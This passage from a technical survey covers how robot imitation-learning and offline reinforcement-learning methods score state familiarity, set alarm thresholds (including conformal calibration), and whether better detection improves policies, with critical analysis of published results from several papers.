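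ρ(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ · N(z; μᵢ, σᵢ).

The right place for the gripper depends on where the object is, so this network needs an image as well. The researchers give it the first image of the run, along with whether the gripper is open or closed. The current image would make the estimate useless because it shows the gripper's position, which is the z whose density the network is estimating. The network could place a narrow peak at that position, and every position would then look familiar. The first image shows where the object starts but not where the gripper will be later.

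The recovery action follows the slope of the density upwards:

π_R(s) = η · ∇ρ(E(s)), with η = 0.05.

Here a change in the code is an action, so the robot can follow this gradient directly. With most encoders, it would need another model to find an action that moves the code in the gradient's direction.

The final action blends the recovery action with that of the cloned policy, whose weight is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + ε)/τ)), with ε = 2 and τ = 0.5.

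As published, this formula can't work if ρ is a density. Densities are never negative, so the cloned policy's weight would always be at least 0.98 and the robot would hardly ever recover. The formula makes sense if the program subtracts ε, or if ρ is the log density. Which explanation is right matters far from the data, where the density is nearly flat but the log density is not.

The choice of units also changes the density. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction has a peak density of 508 per cubic metre, or 0.0005 per cubic centimetre, so an offset of 2 that suits one unit would be useless in the other.

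The main task was to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The cloned policy and the density model learned from 120 demonstrations, and each method had 20 trials:

| Test | Cloning: grasped | Cloning: dropped in target | With recovery: grasped | With recovery: dropped in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 25% | 25% | 70% | 55% |
| Policy trained on actions shifted by one step | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
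| Gripper pushed in a random direction first | 30% | 10% | 100% | 70% |

The gain after a push is far too large to be chance. The gain from a normal start is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap of 5 successes against 11 about one time in ten. In the push test, the researchers placed the object where the cloned policy could normally complete the task, so the unfamiliar part was the gripper's position, which is what the code measures.

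The second test simulates a delay between the camera and the arm. Cloning alone failed every time, but the same policy with recovery did almost as well as in the first test. The recovery motion therefore seems to do more than return the gripper to familiar places. It may also pull the gripper towards the grasping position, if the demonstrations were densest there because the operator slowed down.

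The researchers then reused the encoder for a different task, pushing the cylinder to the target, with 60 new demonstrations for the policy and the density model. Success rose only from 20% to 25%, or one more success if there were again 20 trials. This may be because the cylinder keeps moving during a push, while the density still depends on its position in the first image.

This encoder collapses features by design, keeping only three numbers. The familiarity score may therefore not change if the object rolls away halfway through. The rule E(s′) = E(s) + a also fails when an obstacle blocks the action and the gripper stays in place, so a recovery motion based on the encoding could lead into the obstacle. The experiments compare the policy with and without recovery but don't test another encoder, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from equivariance.

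### Object keypoints

If the gripper is in a familiar place but the object is not, the robot needs to move the object. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) therefore scores how familiar the object's pose is. A pose estimator finds the object's position and orientation in each image. The method then computes where several fixed points on the object, called keypoints, lie in space and fits a mixture of Gaussians to each keypoint's positions in the demonstrations.

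Keypoints also avoid the problem of mixing units. A pose combines position in metres with rotation in radians, so a distance between poses needs a weight to make the two comparable. Keypoint coordinates are all in metres, so the object's size determines how much rotation counts relative to translation. For example, when an object turns by 90°, a point 5 cm from its centre moves 7.1 cm.

When the average density of the keypoints is too low, the robot moves the object toward higher density. The density is almost flat far from the data, so the researchers replace the length of its gradient with a quantity that grows as the gradient shrinks, which makes the object move faster when it is further from the data. They also average the directions over all the keypoints and shift every keypoint by the same amount. The planned motion therefore never turns the object, even if its orientation is what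 makes the state unfamiliar.

A separate policy turns the planned motion into robot actions. It learns from the original demonstrations, expressed relative to the object's starting pose, so a grasp recorded on one side of the table also works on the other.

The demonstrations for each task covered only part of the table, and the tests started with the object elsewhere. These are the success rates:

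| Task | Familiar start, no recovery | Unfamiliar start, no recovery | Unfamiliar start, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Placing a square part on a peg (simulated) | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Placing a bottle on a plate (real robot) | 60% | 0% | 70% |

On two of the tasks, the robot did better from an unfamiliar start with recovery than from a familiar one without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that recovery moves the object to where demonstrations are densest, which makes the task easier. The method also collected new training data in the simulated tasks. After further training on 100 recovery runs, the policies succeeded from unfamiliar starts 80% and 76% of the time without the recovery module.

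The tests suit the representation because only the object's position on the table is unfamiliar. Keypoints can't represent a change in lighting or an extra object, although either could cause errors in a policy that works from images. The method also needs a model of the object and doesn't handle objects that bend or have moving parts.

### The policy's own encoder

A policy that works from images already contains an encoder, and its code keeps what the policy uses to choose actions. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, measure familiarity in this code as the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state:

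δ(z) = ‖z − z_nearest‖².

When δ is too high, a dynamics model predicts the code that would follow from a proposed action. The method then adjusts the action to bring the predicted code closer to the demonstrations.

The researchers tested whether the encoder matters by keeping this score and changing only the code. One alternative was DINOv2, a general image model trained without any robot task, whose output for an image is 256 vectors of 384 numbers each. The other was an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the camera images. They compared success rates on two simulated tasks, fitting a square part on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms:

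| Encoder for the score | Square part | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Policy's own encoder | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Reconstruction | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The reconstruction code made the policy worse on one task and didn't help on the other. An autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so the table and background can count for more than a small part in the gripper. DINOv2 came within two or three successes in 50 trials of the policy's own encoder. Sun and Song suggest that DINOv2's code includes details irrelevant to the task.

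Changing the state representation is one of the cleaner ways to test it, because the data, the policy and the form of the score stay the same. But the dynamics model also has to predict states in the new representation, and some representations may be harder to predict. A lower success rate could therefore come from worse predictions, even if the distances identify unfamiliar states equally well.

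On real robots, the researchers used only the policy's own encoder. When the task was to fit a belt around two pulleys, the correction raised successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. In another task, a robot had to place a cup on a saucer, using a policy trained on 1,447 demonstrations from many rooms but none from the test room. When the camera started with neither object in view, the demonstrations nearest in the encoder's code still guided the robot to tilt the camera towards the table, so the code was apparently not too sensitive to the change of room.

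The weakness of this choice is that if the policy fails because its encoder discards an important detail, the distance can't reflect that detail either. DINOv2 doesn't depend on the policy's encoder, so it could detect some of these failures despite its lower scores here.

### Embeddings of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Their internal codes, or embeddings, come from training on many tasks, so distances between them might carry over to a new task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tests this for failure detection with three such models. In each simulated experiment, the detectors learned from seven tasks and were tested on those and three others.

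The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Chance is 50%. These are the results in simulation, first for the seven known tasks and then for the three new ones:

| Model and benchmark | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance to neighbours | logpZO | Trained failure detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 67.0% → 51.3% | 75.8% → 63.9% | 65.8% → 54.5% | 85.2% → 83.4% |
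| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 78.8% → 63.4% | 58.0% → 62.3% | 78.6% → 68.1% | 88.5% → 89.2% |
| π₀.₅, VLABench | 63.7% → 61.1% | 53.5% → 70.4% | 61.8% → 67.4% | 85.6% → 71.3% |

With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance was almost useless on new tasks. A new instruction and new objects probably change the embedding whether or not the robot is succeeding, so the distance reflects the change of task as well as any failure. With the other two models, however, the neighbour distance did better on new tasks than on familiar ones.

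Which score works best also depends on the embedding. On the known LIBERO-10 tasks, the neighbour distance did 9 points better than the Mahalanobis distance with OpenVLA's embeddings but 21 points worse with π₀'s. The two models also fail at different rates and perhaps in different ways, so the embeddings may not explain the whole reversal.

These scores depend on recorded failures as well as familiarity, so a drop on new tasks could mean that the recorded failures don't resemble the new ones.

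The paper also varies which of OpenVLA's 32 layers supplies the embedding, but only for its trained failure detector. Later layers worked somewhat better than early ones, and the good layers were within about 3 points of one another. The choice of layer might matter more for a plain distance, which, unlike the trained detector, can't learn which parts of an embedding to use.

### Distances learned from rewards and transitions

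Another approach is to learn a representation in which distance reflects the environment's dynamics. Logged runs provide some of this information directly, because two states that are 20 steps apart in one run are at most 20 steps apart by the shortest route. But they give no such bound for states in different runs that never meet. An unfamiliar state that appears in no run has no bound either, so the encoder has to extrapolate its distance from the logged states.

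Bisimulation compares states by their rewards as well as by where they lead. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the distance between two states as

G(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · E[G(s₁′, s₂′)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards under the behaviour policy, s₁′ and s₂′ are the next states, and γ discounts later differences. If brighter light affects neither the rewards nor how the robot moves, it adds nothing to the distance. This makes bisimulation attractive for images.

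Bisimulation codes have worked well when the agent can keep collecting data but often badly in offline learning. Zang and colleagues trace part of the problem to missing transitions. Suppose the log contains one step from each of two states, both with reward 0, but nothing about what happens after those steps. Let the true distance between the two states be 0. The encoder can still give them a distance of 9.9 if it gives their next states a distance of 10. With γ = 0.99, the equation holds exactly:

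9.9 = 0 + 0.99 · 10.

The distance is wrong by 9.9, yet the training error is zero, as it would be for any other number. Value functions have the same problem because they also learn from their own estimates at the next step. Such errors are less likely when the dataset has few gaps, but gaps are why a familiarity score is needed.

The scale of the rewards can also cause problems. If rewards can differ by up to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the distance between two states can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Some methods use the cosine distance between codes, which can't exceed 2, so their codes can't represent distances that large. The researchers warn that poor scaling can make the codes collapse. If a log contains no rewards at all, the equation holds when every distance is zero, and every state can then have the same code.

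Two changes to the training improved the policies learned with two existing bisimulation methods, MICo and SimSR, on D4RL and on a version of it with camera images. The first change rescales the rewards to suit the distance. The second replaces ordinary averaging with expectile regression, an asymmetric kind of averaging that reduces overfitting to incomplete data.

A state representation that improves the policy doesn't necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar states. Bisimulation merges states with the same expected rewards now and later, even if one appears thousands of times in the log and the other never does. Treating such states alike helps a value function, but the encoding then can't be used to distinguish the state the data cover from the one they don't.

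## Setting the threshold

A familiarity score ranks states, but a robot or a training program also has to know at which point in the ranking to act. ROC AUC can't supply this, because it involves no threshold. Suppose familiar states have unfamiliarity scores that average 0, unfamiliar states have scores that average 2.33, and both follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The ROC AUC is then 0.95, yet the same ranking allows very different decisions:

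| Threshold | Familiar states flagged | Unfamiliar states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 85% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 75% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% |

The best row depends on how bad a needless stop is, how bad a missed one is, and how common unfamiliar states are. If one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 95% of the alarms in the last row are false.

Moving the threshold can't fix a bad ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats ranking and calibration as separate problems that need separate mechanisms.

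### Percentiles and tuned values

The simplest rule is to score logged states held out from training and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. This requires only familiar data and limits the share of familiar states flagged to about 1%, but it does not control how many unfamiliar states go unflagged. The threshold also depends on few points, because only ten of 1,000 held-out states score above it, and those ten may all come from one unusual episode.

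Ni and colleagues tested several percentiles as cut-offs for model rollouts. Their method, NEUBAY, measures the disagreement among 100 dynamics models and ends a rollout when it exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement on the logged data. These are the average scores on D4RL and on NeoRL, a second benchmark with the same three robots:

| Quantile | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
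| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 1.0 (the maximum) | 80.1 | 64.7 |

The loosest cut-off did best, even though a single odd log entry can set the maximum, as in SUMO. NEUBAY does not penalize unfamiliar actions, so it needs the long rollouts that a loose cut-off allows. Long rollouts rely more on predicted rewards and less on the value function's estimate for the final state. With short rollouts, NEUBAY's value estimates rose far above the rewards the policy earned. A method with a penalty might work with a stricter cut-off.

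*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lets the designer choose a number of steps k instead of a percentile. At the end of a warm-up phase, the method records the model's uncertainty k steps ahead, then ends later rollouts when their uncertainty reaches that level. A step count is easy to interpret, but it does not correspond to any particular error rate.

Another option is to try several thresholds and keep the one whose policy earns the most reward in the real environment. This optimizes the right quantity, but it requires the trial runs that offline learning is supposed to avoid. The practice is still common. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings of NEUBAY this way for each dataset, and note that the methods they compare against were also tuned this way. Benchmark scores therefore tend to show what a method achieves with repeated testing, which isn't possible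 for a hospital that has only a log of past treatments.

### Penalties and blends

A blend like that of Reichlin and colleagues avoids the sudden switch at a hard threshold. If u is the unfamiliarity score, the normal policy can get the weight

1 / (1 + exp((u − τ)/w)),

which is one half at the threshold τ and 5% at τ + 3w. The designer now has to choose the width w as well as τ, and neither number guarantees an error rate. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adjusts the choice of action at run time, using the standard deviation among several value networks as its measure of unfamiliarity.

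A reward penalty doesn't need a threshold, but its strength λ still needs tuning. Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, dividing the disagreement by its average over the log so that λ would mean roughly the same thing on every dataset. The average D4RL locomotion score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with λ = 0.2 and 57.4 with λ = 5. The effect varied widely between tasks. A penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but even λ = 0.04 cut the average on four maze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

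### Repeated checks

A controller applies the threshold at every step, so false alarms accumulate over an episode. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of familiar states and an episode has 1,000 independent steps, the probability of no false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, so 99.996% of ordinary episodes contain at least one. To limit false alarms to 5% of episodes, the rule could wrongly flag only one familiar state in about 19,500. Setting a threshold at such an extreme percentile requires tens of thousands of independent states.

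Consecutive states are not independent, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer episodes than they would be if every step were independent. If the score keeps the same value for 100 steps at a time, a 1,000-step episode contains only ten independent checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, 9.6% of episodes then have a false alarm, although the average is still ten flagged steps per episode. Real scores lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so the false-alarm rate per episode can't be calculated from the rate per step alone.

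Waiting for two flagged steps in a row reduces the false-alarm rate to about 9% if the steps are independent, but has no effect if the score stays constant for 100 steps. FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, adds up the scores in a sliding window of recent steps. The paper tests this with logpZO, a score equal to the squared length of a flow's noise vector. Judging each step separately flagged most successful runs, while using the window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

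Reducing each trajectory to a single number, such as its highest score, avoids having to model the correlation between steps. This works however the steps within a trajectory depend on one another, as long as the trajectories are comparable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores over 50 steps and then takes the maximum.

### Conformal prediction

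Conformal prediction turns these maxima into a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate α per episode:

1. Run the policy until it has n successful episodes that played no part in training the score.
2. Find the highest unfamiliarity score in each episode.
3. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at number k in the sorted list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm if the score in a new episode ever exceeds the threshold.

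*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses n = 19 and α = 0.05. Then k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new successful episode raises an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of all 20. If every ordering of the 20 episodes is equally likely, this happens one time in 20, whatever the distribution of the scores.

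That condition is called exchangeability. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy it. With fewer than 19 episodes, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. A guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 episodes.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 19 episodes has a 14% chance of giving a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. Leaving out the "+ 1" can raise the false-alarm rate. With 20 episodes, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest episode maximum, which a new episode exceeds 9.5% of the time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses such an uncorrected percentile and therefore calls its error level approximate.

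The guarantee limits false alarms in successful, familiar episodes but not missed failures, and even random scores would satisfy it. Limiting missed failures in the same way would require a calibration set of failed episodes.

### Thresholds that vary over a task

Scores often rise and fall in the course of a normal task, so a constant threshold can be too loose at the start and too strict in the middle. A time-varying threshold needs two groups of successful episodes. The first group gives the average score μ(t) at each time t and a typical spread s(t). For each episode in the second group, one finds the largest deviation,

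D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

Applying the conformal rule to these deviations gives a number h, and the threshold is μ(t) + h·s(t). Because D is a maximum over the whole episode, the guarantee still applies to all of it. The 2025 paper *SAFE* uses this construction in its failure detector for vision-language-action models.

FIPER's researchers compared it with two alternatives, over five tasks and with nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%:

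| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes left alone | Average alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, calibrated on whole episodes | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Constant, calibrated on whole episodes | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

The separate percentiles do not correct for repeated checks and falsely flag 35% of successful runs, but they also catch more failures and catch them earlier. Even the other two rules give more false alarms than their nominal rates. The tests included successes in altered conditions, and the researchers calibrated on the same episodes that trained the score. For the two real-world tasks they had only ten episodes, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

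In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the benefit of a time-varying threshold depended on the robot's policy. When the policy was π₀, the trained failure detector reached 89% balanced accuracy on new tasks with a time-varying threshold and 70% with a constant conformal one. When the policy was OpenVLA, it reached 83% with either threshold.

A time-varying threshold assumes that step 200 of a new run corresponds to step 200 of the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a change in conditions can make the robot work faster or slower. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) also uses a constant threshold, but to save computation, and trims its videos to equal length so that long ones don't dominate the calibration.

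### FAIL-Detect and random network distillation

The most detailed comparison of scores under one threshold rule comes from Xu and colleagues. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, trains a score on successful demonstrations only, then sets a time-varying threshold from successful runs of the robot's policy, with α = 0.05. They compared nine scores:

- Two come from a normalizing flow fitted to observations: the log density (lopO) and logpZO.
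- Random network distillation (RND) and a measure of how curved a flow's paths are look for inputs that a trained network handles badly.
- Two further networks, NatPN and DER, estimate their own uncertainty.
- PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an encoded observation to the nearest of 64 cluster centres.
- STAC samples 256 action plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous step's plans where the two overlap in time.
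- SPARC measures how smooth the planned movement is.

RND is the main alternative to density and distance scores. Its score is ‖f(x) − g(x)‖², the error of a network f trained on familiar inputs to imitate a fixed random network g. A high score means that x is unfamiliar. RND doesn't need a density estimate, stored data or an ensemble.

The error between f and g identifies unfamiliar states only if f fails to imitate g away from the data, and training does not ensure that. For example, if g(x) = 2x and f is also a straight line, fitting f to two familiar points makes it match g everywhere, so every state looks familiar. Real networks are nonlinear and generalize less perfectly, but how fast the error grows away from the data still depends on their design.

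The simulated tasks were fitting a square part on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame. Xu and colleagues calibrated on roughly 750 to 990 successful runs per task for their main policy. They tested under normal conditions and with the camera suddenly raised by 10 cm. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons:

| Score | Among the best three for accuracy | Best for accuracy | Among the fastest three (of 8) |
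|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | not given |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The paper gives logpZO's number of wins as both 9 and 10. Even with the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76%, which left many errors.

STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended, partly because of its threshold. The original method adds up STAC's score over the run and compares the sum with a constant. On the square part under normal conditions, where a successful run takes 151 steps, a time-varying threshold moved the average alarm from step 352 to step 119. Across all tasks, it improved 13 of 16 results, but weighted accuracy with the hammer and the raised camera fell from 0.72 to 0.46.

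On hardware, two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The altered conditions included a person pulling the towel, a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, and a green cleaning towel where the demonstrations had only white and grey ones. STAC was too slow to run. Of 12 comparisons, logpZO was best in 7 and in the top three in 9. RND was in the top three in 8 but never best, and PCA-kmeans was in the top three in 7 and best in one. The best score averaged about 74% balanced accuracy. Learned scores gave the earliest alarm in three of six settings, and most scores, including logpZO and RND, raised alarms well before a successful run would have ended.

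The hardware thresholds were set using much less data. In five of the eight set-ups, fewer than 19 runs determined the width of the band, so the 5% guarantee can't hold there. Thresholds from normal conditions also transferred poorly to an altered starting scene, where most scores gave many more false alarms and some flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating on successes from the altered scene helped, but the robot must first succeed there often enough to supply them.

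Both leading scores, logpZO and RND, did less well in later comparisons. Over FIPER's five tasks, logpZO had an average balanced accuracy of 69%, and RND, applied to the policy's encoded observations, had 67%. RND raised its alarms earlier, 18% of the way through the longest run compared with 35% for logpZO. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, RND was close to chance with OpenVLA, at 53% on known tasks and 51% on new ones. That study applied RND to the model's action embeddings, so the input may matter as much as the method.

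### What an alarm shows

FAIL-Detect treats failures as out-of-distribution because its training data contain only successes. This worked well in the examples Xu and colleagues inspected, where logpZO rose sharply when the square part slipped from the gripper, when the arms dropped the hammer and when a fold went wrong. But these alarms came as the failure happened, too late to prevent a drop. Xu and colleagues also found that scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

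An unfamiliar scene also doesn't always lead to failure. The green towel was new from the first step, yet the robot sometimes cleaned up the spill with it. In FIPER's tests, PCA-kmeans raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. FIPER reduces these false alarms by requiring uncertain actions as well as unfamiliar observations. However, this makes it a failure detector, and a recovery controller may need to act before the policy becomes uncertain.

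Failure detectors sometimes appear to work only because failed runs last longer. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so a score that grows with time will eventually flag them. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone flagged every failure and only 10% of successful runs. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest one for each task, elapsed time had an ROC AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

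Early alarms can also mislead, because a detector that flags every run immediately has an excellent detection time but is useless, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out. FIPER therefore scores a detected failure as 1 minus the fraction of the run that had passed at the alarm, and averages the result with the share of successful runs that were not flagged. A detector that flags everything at the first step then scores only 0.5.

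### When the policy or the environment changes

Wear, sensor drift, a new operator or different lighting can all break exchangeability. So can improving the policy, because the new policy visits different states. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that this happens at every update. It adds a margin to the old limit, large enough to cover the greatest shift the update could cause. This keeps the guarantee if the bound on the shift is correct, but a large margin makes an alarm threshold miss more failures.

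Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration example x a weight q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the old data and q is the density under the new policy. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that this is justified for a model that predicts the next state if the new policy changes only how often each state and action occur, not what follows them. The old data must also cover every state and action that occurs under the new policy. Where p is zero, the weight is undefined, so the correction fails in the states that a familiarity score should detect.

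The weights are also hard to compute in high dimensions, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges. A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a new policy is 1% more likely to take each recorded action, a trajectory of 1,000 steps gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few such trajectories can determine the threshold. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), most weighted methods also take the change as given and do not help choose a new policy that keeps risk within a limit.

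A more practical approach is to include altered conditions in the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) reran robot policies with extra objects in view and reworded instructions, then used these runs to calibrate the SAFE detector. In four tests under changed conditions, recalibration alone raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by between 0.004 and 0.040. Also retraining the detector on altered runs brought the gains to between 0.014 and 0.133. They do not assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with later ones, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. How much the method helps depends on how well someone has predicted the changes.

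Jadhav and colleagues adjust the threshold during use. Only a successful run can contain a false alarm, so after each success they update

τ ← τ + η(F − α),

where F is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine quiet successes, which is the target rate of 10%. For scores between 0 and 1, the long-run rate after N successes is within 21/N of the target, with no assumption of exchangeability. After 1,000 successes, that is about two percentage points.

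This bound is an average over all conditions so far, so false alarms can be frequent just after a change. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed near 10% except when the lighting and the objects changed together. Adjusting the threshold also can't fix scores that no longer rank cases correctly. On recorded runs of real robot arms, a failure detector trained on one task had an ROC AUC of 0.54 after the task or policy changed. Refitting its last layer after every run raised this to 0.66, but someone had to record whether each run had succeeded.

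## Whether better detection gives better policies

A score can rank states well and have a sensible threshold without improving the policy. Testing whether better detection helps requires changing only the score and measuring both detection and return. Tumay and colleagues do this with five density models in one algorithm, GORMPO.

GORMPO trains a policy on model rollouts and lowers the predicted reward r̂ wherever the predicted next state ŝ′ and the action a are unfamiliar:

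r̃ = r̂ − λ · tanh(max(τ − log p̂(ŝ′, a), 0)).

The penalty is zero when the log density is above the threshold τ, the 1st percentile of the log densities on held-out logged data. Below τ, the penalty is λ times the tanh of the shortfall, so it approaches λ as the shortfall grows. A shortfall of 1 nat gives a penalty of 0.76λ, and 3 nats gives 0.995λ.

The five models are a kernel estimate over the 100 nearest neighbours, a variational autoencoder (VAE), the RealNVP flow, a diffusion model, and a neural ODE (a continuous flow). Their log-likelihoods have very different scales. On test data from Walker2d, the average was 21 nats for RealNVP and about −751,000 nats for the diffusion model. To save time, the diffusion model's estimate sums only 20 to 50 of its roughly 1,000 noise levels. The tanh function lets such different models use similar values of λ. But if a model's log-likelihoods vary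 by hundreds of nats, almost every state gets either the full penalty or none, so the position of the threshold matters more than the exact ranking of states.

### What the performance bound assumes

GORMPO comes with a guarantee. Let η(π) be the policy's expected return in the real environment and η̃(π) its return in the learned model with the penalty. Then

η(π) ≥ η̃(π) − (γ·c·ε_approx + λ·ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ),

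where c is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The three errors are those of the dynamics model in familiar regions, the density model and the reward model. The density error is a limit on how wrong the log density can be:

|log p̂(s′, a) − log p(s′, a)| ≤ ε_density for every s′ and a.

Nobody can check this because the true density p of a real dataset is unknown. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge this and instead report the likelihood of held-out logged data, which can be high even when the estimated density of some unfamiliar state is far too high.

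The assumption is also false wherever the behaviour policy could never produce the pair (s′, a), because log p is minus infinity there and most fitted models give a finite value. The proof still holds if the model's density is low enough to trigger the full penalty of 1, which is the correct penalty for an impossible pair. It fails if the model gives an impossible pair a high density, which is the case where a guarantee matters most.

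Even a small density error makes the bound very loose. The theory sets λ = γ·c·C, where C is the maximum rate at which the dynamics model's error grows with the penalty. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, λ is 99 and the density term is 9,900 · ε_density. The largest possible return is 100, so a density error of about 0.01 nats makes the guarantee uninformative. The experiments instead use tuned values of λ between 0.05 and 0.8.

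### Detection on shifted data

For the robot tasks, the researchers thin D4RL's medium-expert datasets by randomly deleting 40% to 48% of the samples within a chosen region of action sizes and rewards. This removes 27.5% of the HalfCheetah data, 22% of the Hopper data and 27% of the Walker2d data. It makes some combinations of action size and reward rare, but doesn't necessarily remove any kind of state.

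The detection test compares five logged trajectories with a copy that has Gaussian noise added to the states and actions. The noise has mean μ, so it shifts every number by μ on average, and a larger μ makes the copy easier to tell from the original.

The VAE was the most consistent detector on HalfCheetah, and RealNVP was the best on Hopper and Walker2d. The diffusion model had the lowest ROC AUC because it gave shifted and unshifted data almost the same likelihoods. The kernel estimate had a high ROC AUC, yet at its threshold it classified states hardly better than chance. The neural ODE flagged nearly all the shifted data, but it also flagged about half of the familiar data, when its threshold should have flagged only 1% of it. The test used only five trajectories, so a few unusual episodes could account for part of this excess.

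The diffusion result may not hold for diffusion models in general. *Beyond Penalization* scores actions by their denoising error and gets an ROC AUC of 0.964 when detecting logged actions with added noise of scale 0.5, and 0.998 with noise of scale 1. This score differs from GORMPO's shortened likelihood sum and is computed for an action given its state rather than for the pair (s′, a). The test is also easy. These robots accept motor commands between −1 and 1. If a six-number action starts at the centre of that range, noise of scale 1 pushes at least one number outside it about 90% of the time, so checking the limits would catch most of these noisy actions.

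### Returns on the thinned datasets

The researchers add the penalty to two existing methods. MBPO trains on model rollouts with no protection against unfamiliar states, while MOBILE already lowers values where an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. These are the average scores over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Density penalty | HalfCheetah, MBPO | HalfCheetah, MOBILE | Hopper, MOBILE | Walker2d, MOBILE |
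|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 ± 8.2 | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 116.0 ± 2.4 |
| VAE | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 117.0 ± 4.3 |
| RealNVP | 86.0 ± 8.3 | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 118.0 ± 2.7 |
| Diffusion | 85.7 ± 4.2 | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 117.0 ± 4.5 |
| Neural ODE | 80.3 ± 13.7 | 104.8 ± 0.4 | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

With MBPO on HalfCheetah, the best detector gave the best policy, and its gain of 26 points is too large to be chance. But the diffusion model, the worst detector, still gave a gain of 22 points. The result shows that MBPO needs some penalty, but is much weaker evidence about which penalty to use.

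On Hopper, the best detector made no difference, while the worst raised the score by 18 points. The spread of RealNVP's scores suggests that two of its runs reached about 113 and the third only about 60. The results with no penalty and with the kernel penalty (95.2 ± 30.0) suggest a similar split. If so, three of the 18 Hopper runs failed, one each for three of the six versions. If every version had a one-in-six risk of failure per run, any given version would still have no failures in three runs 58% of the time. The Hopper ranking may therefore reflect only chance.

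RealNVP's lead on Walker2d is also too small to mean much. It scored two points above the version with no penalty, which is about one standard error of the difference. The neural ODE's collapse is harder to dismiss as noise, and Tumay and colleagues link it to a penalty that fluctuated during training.

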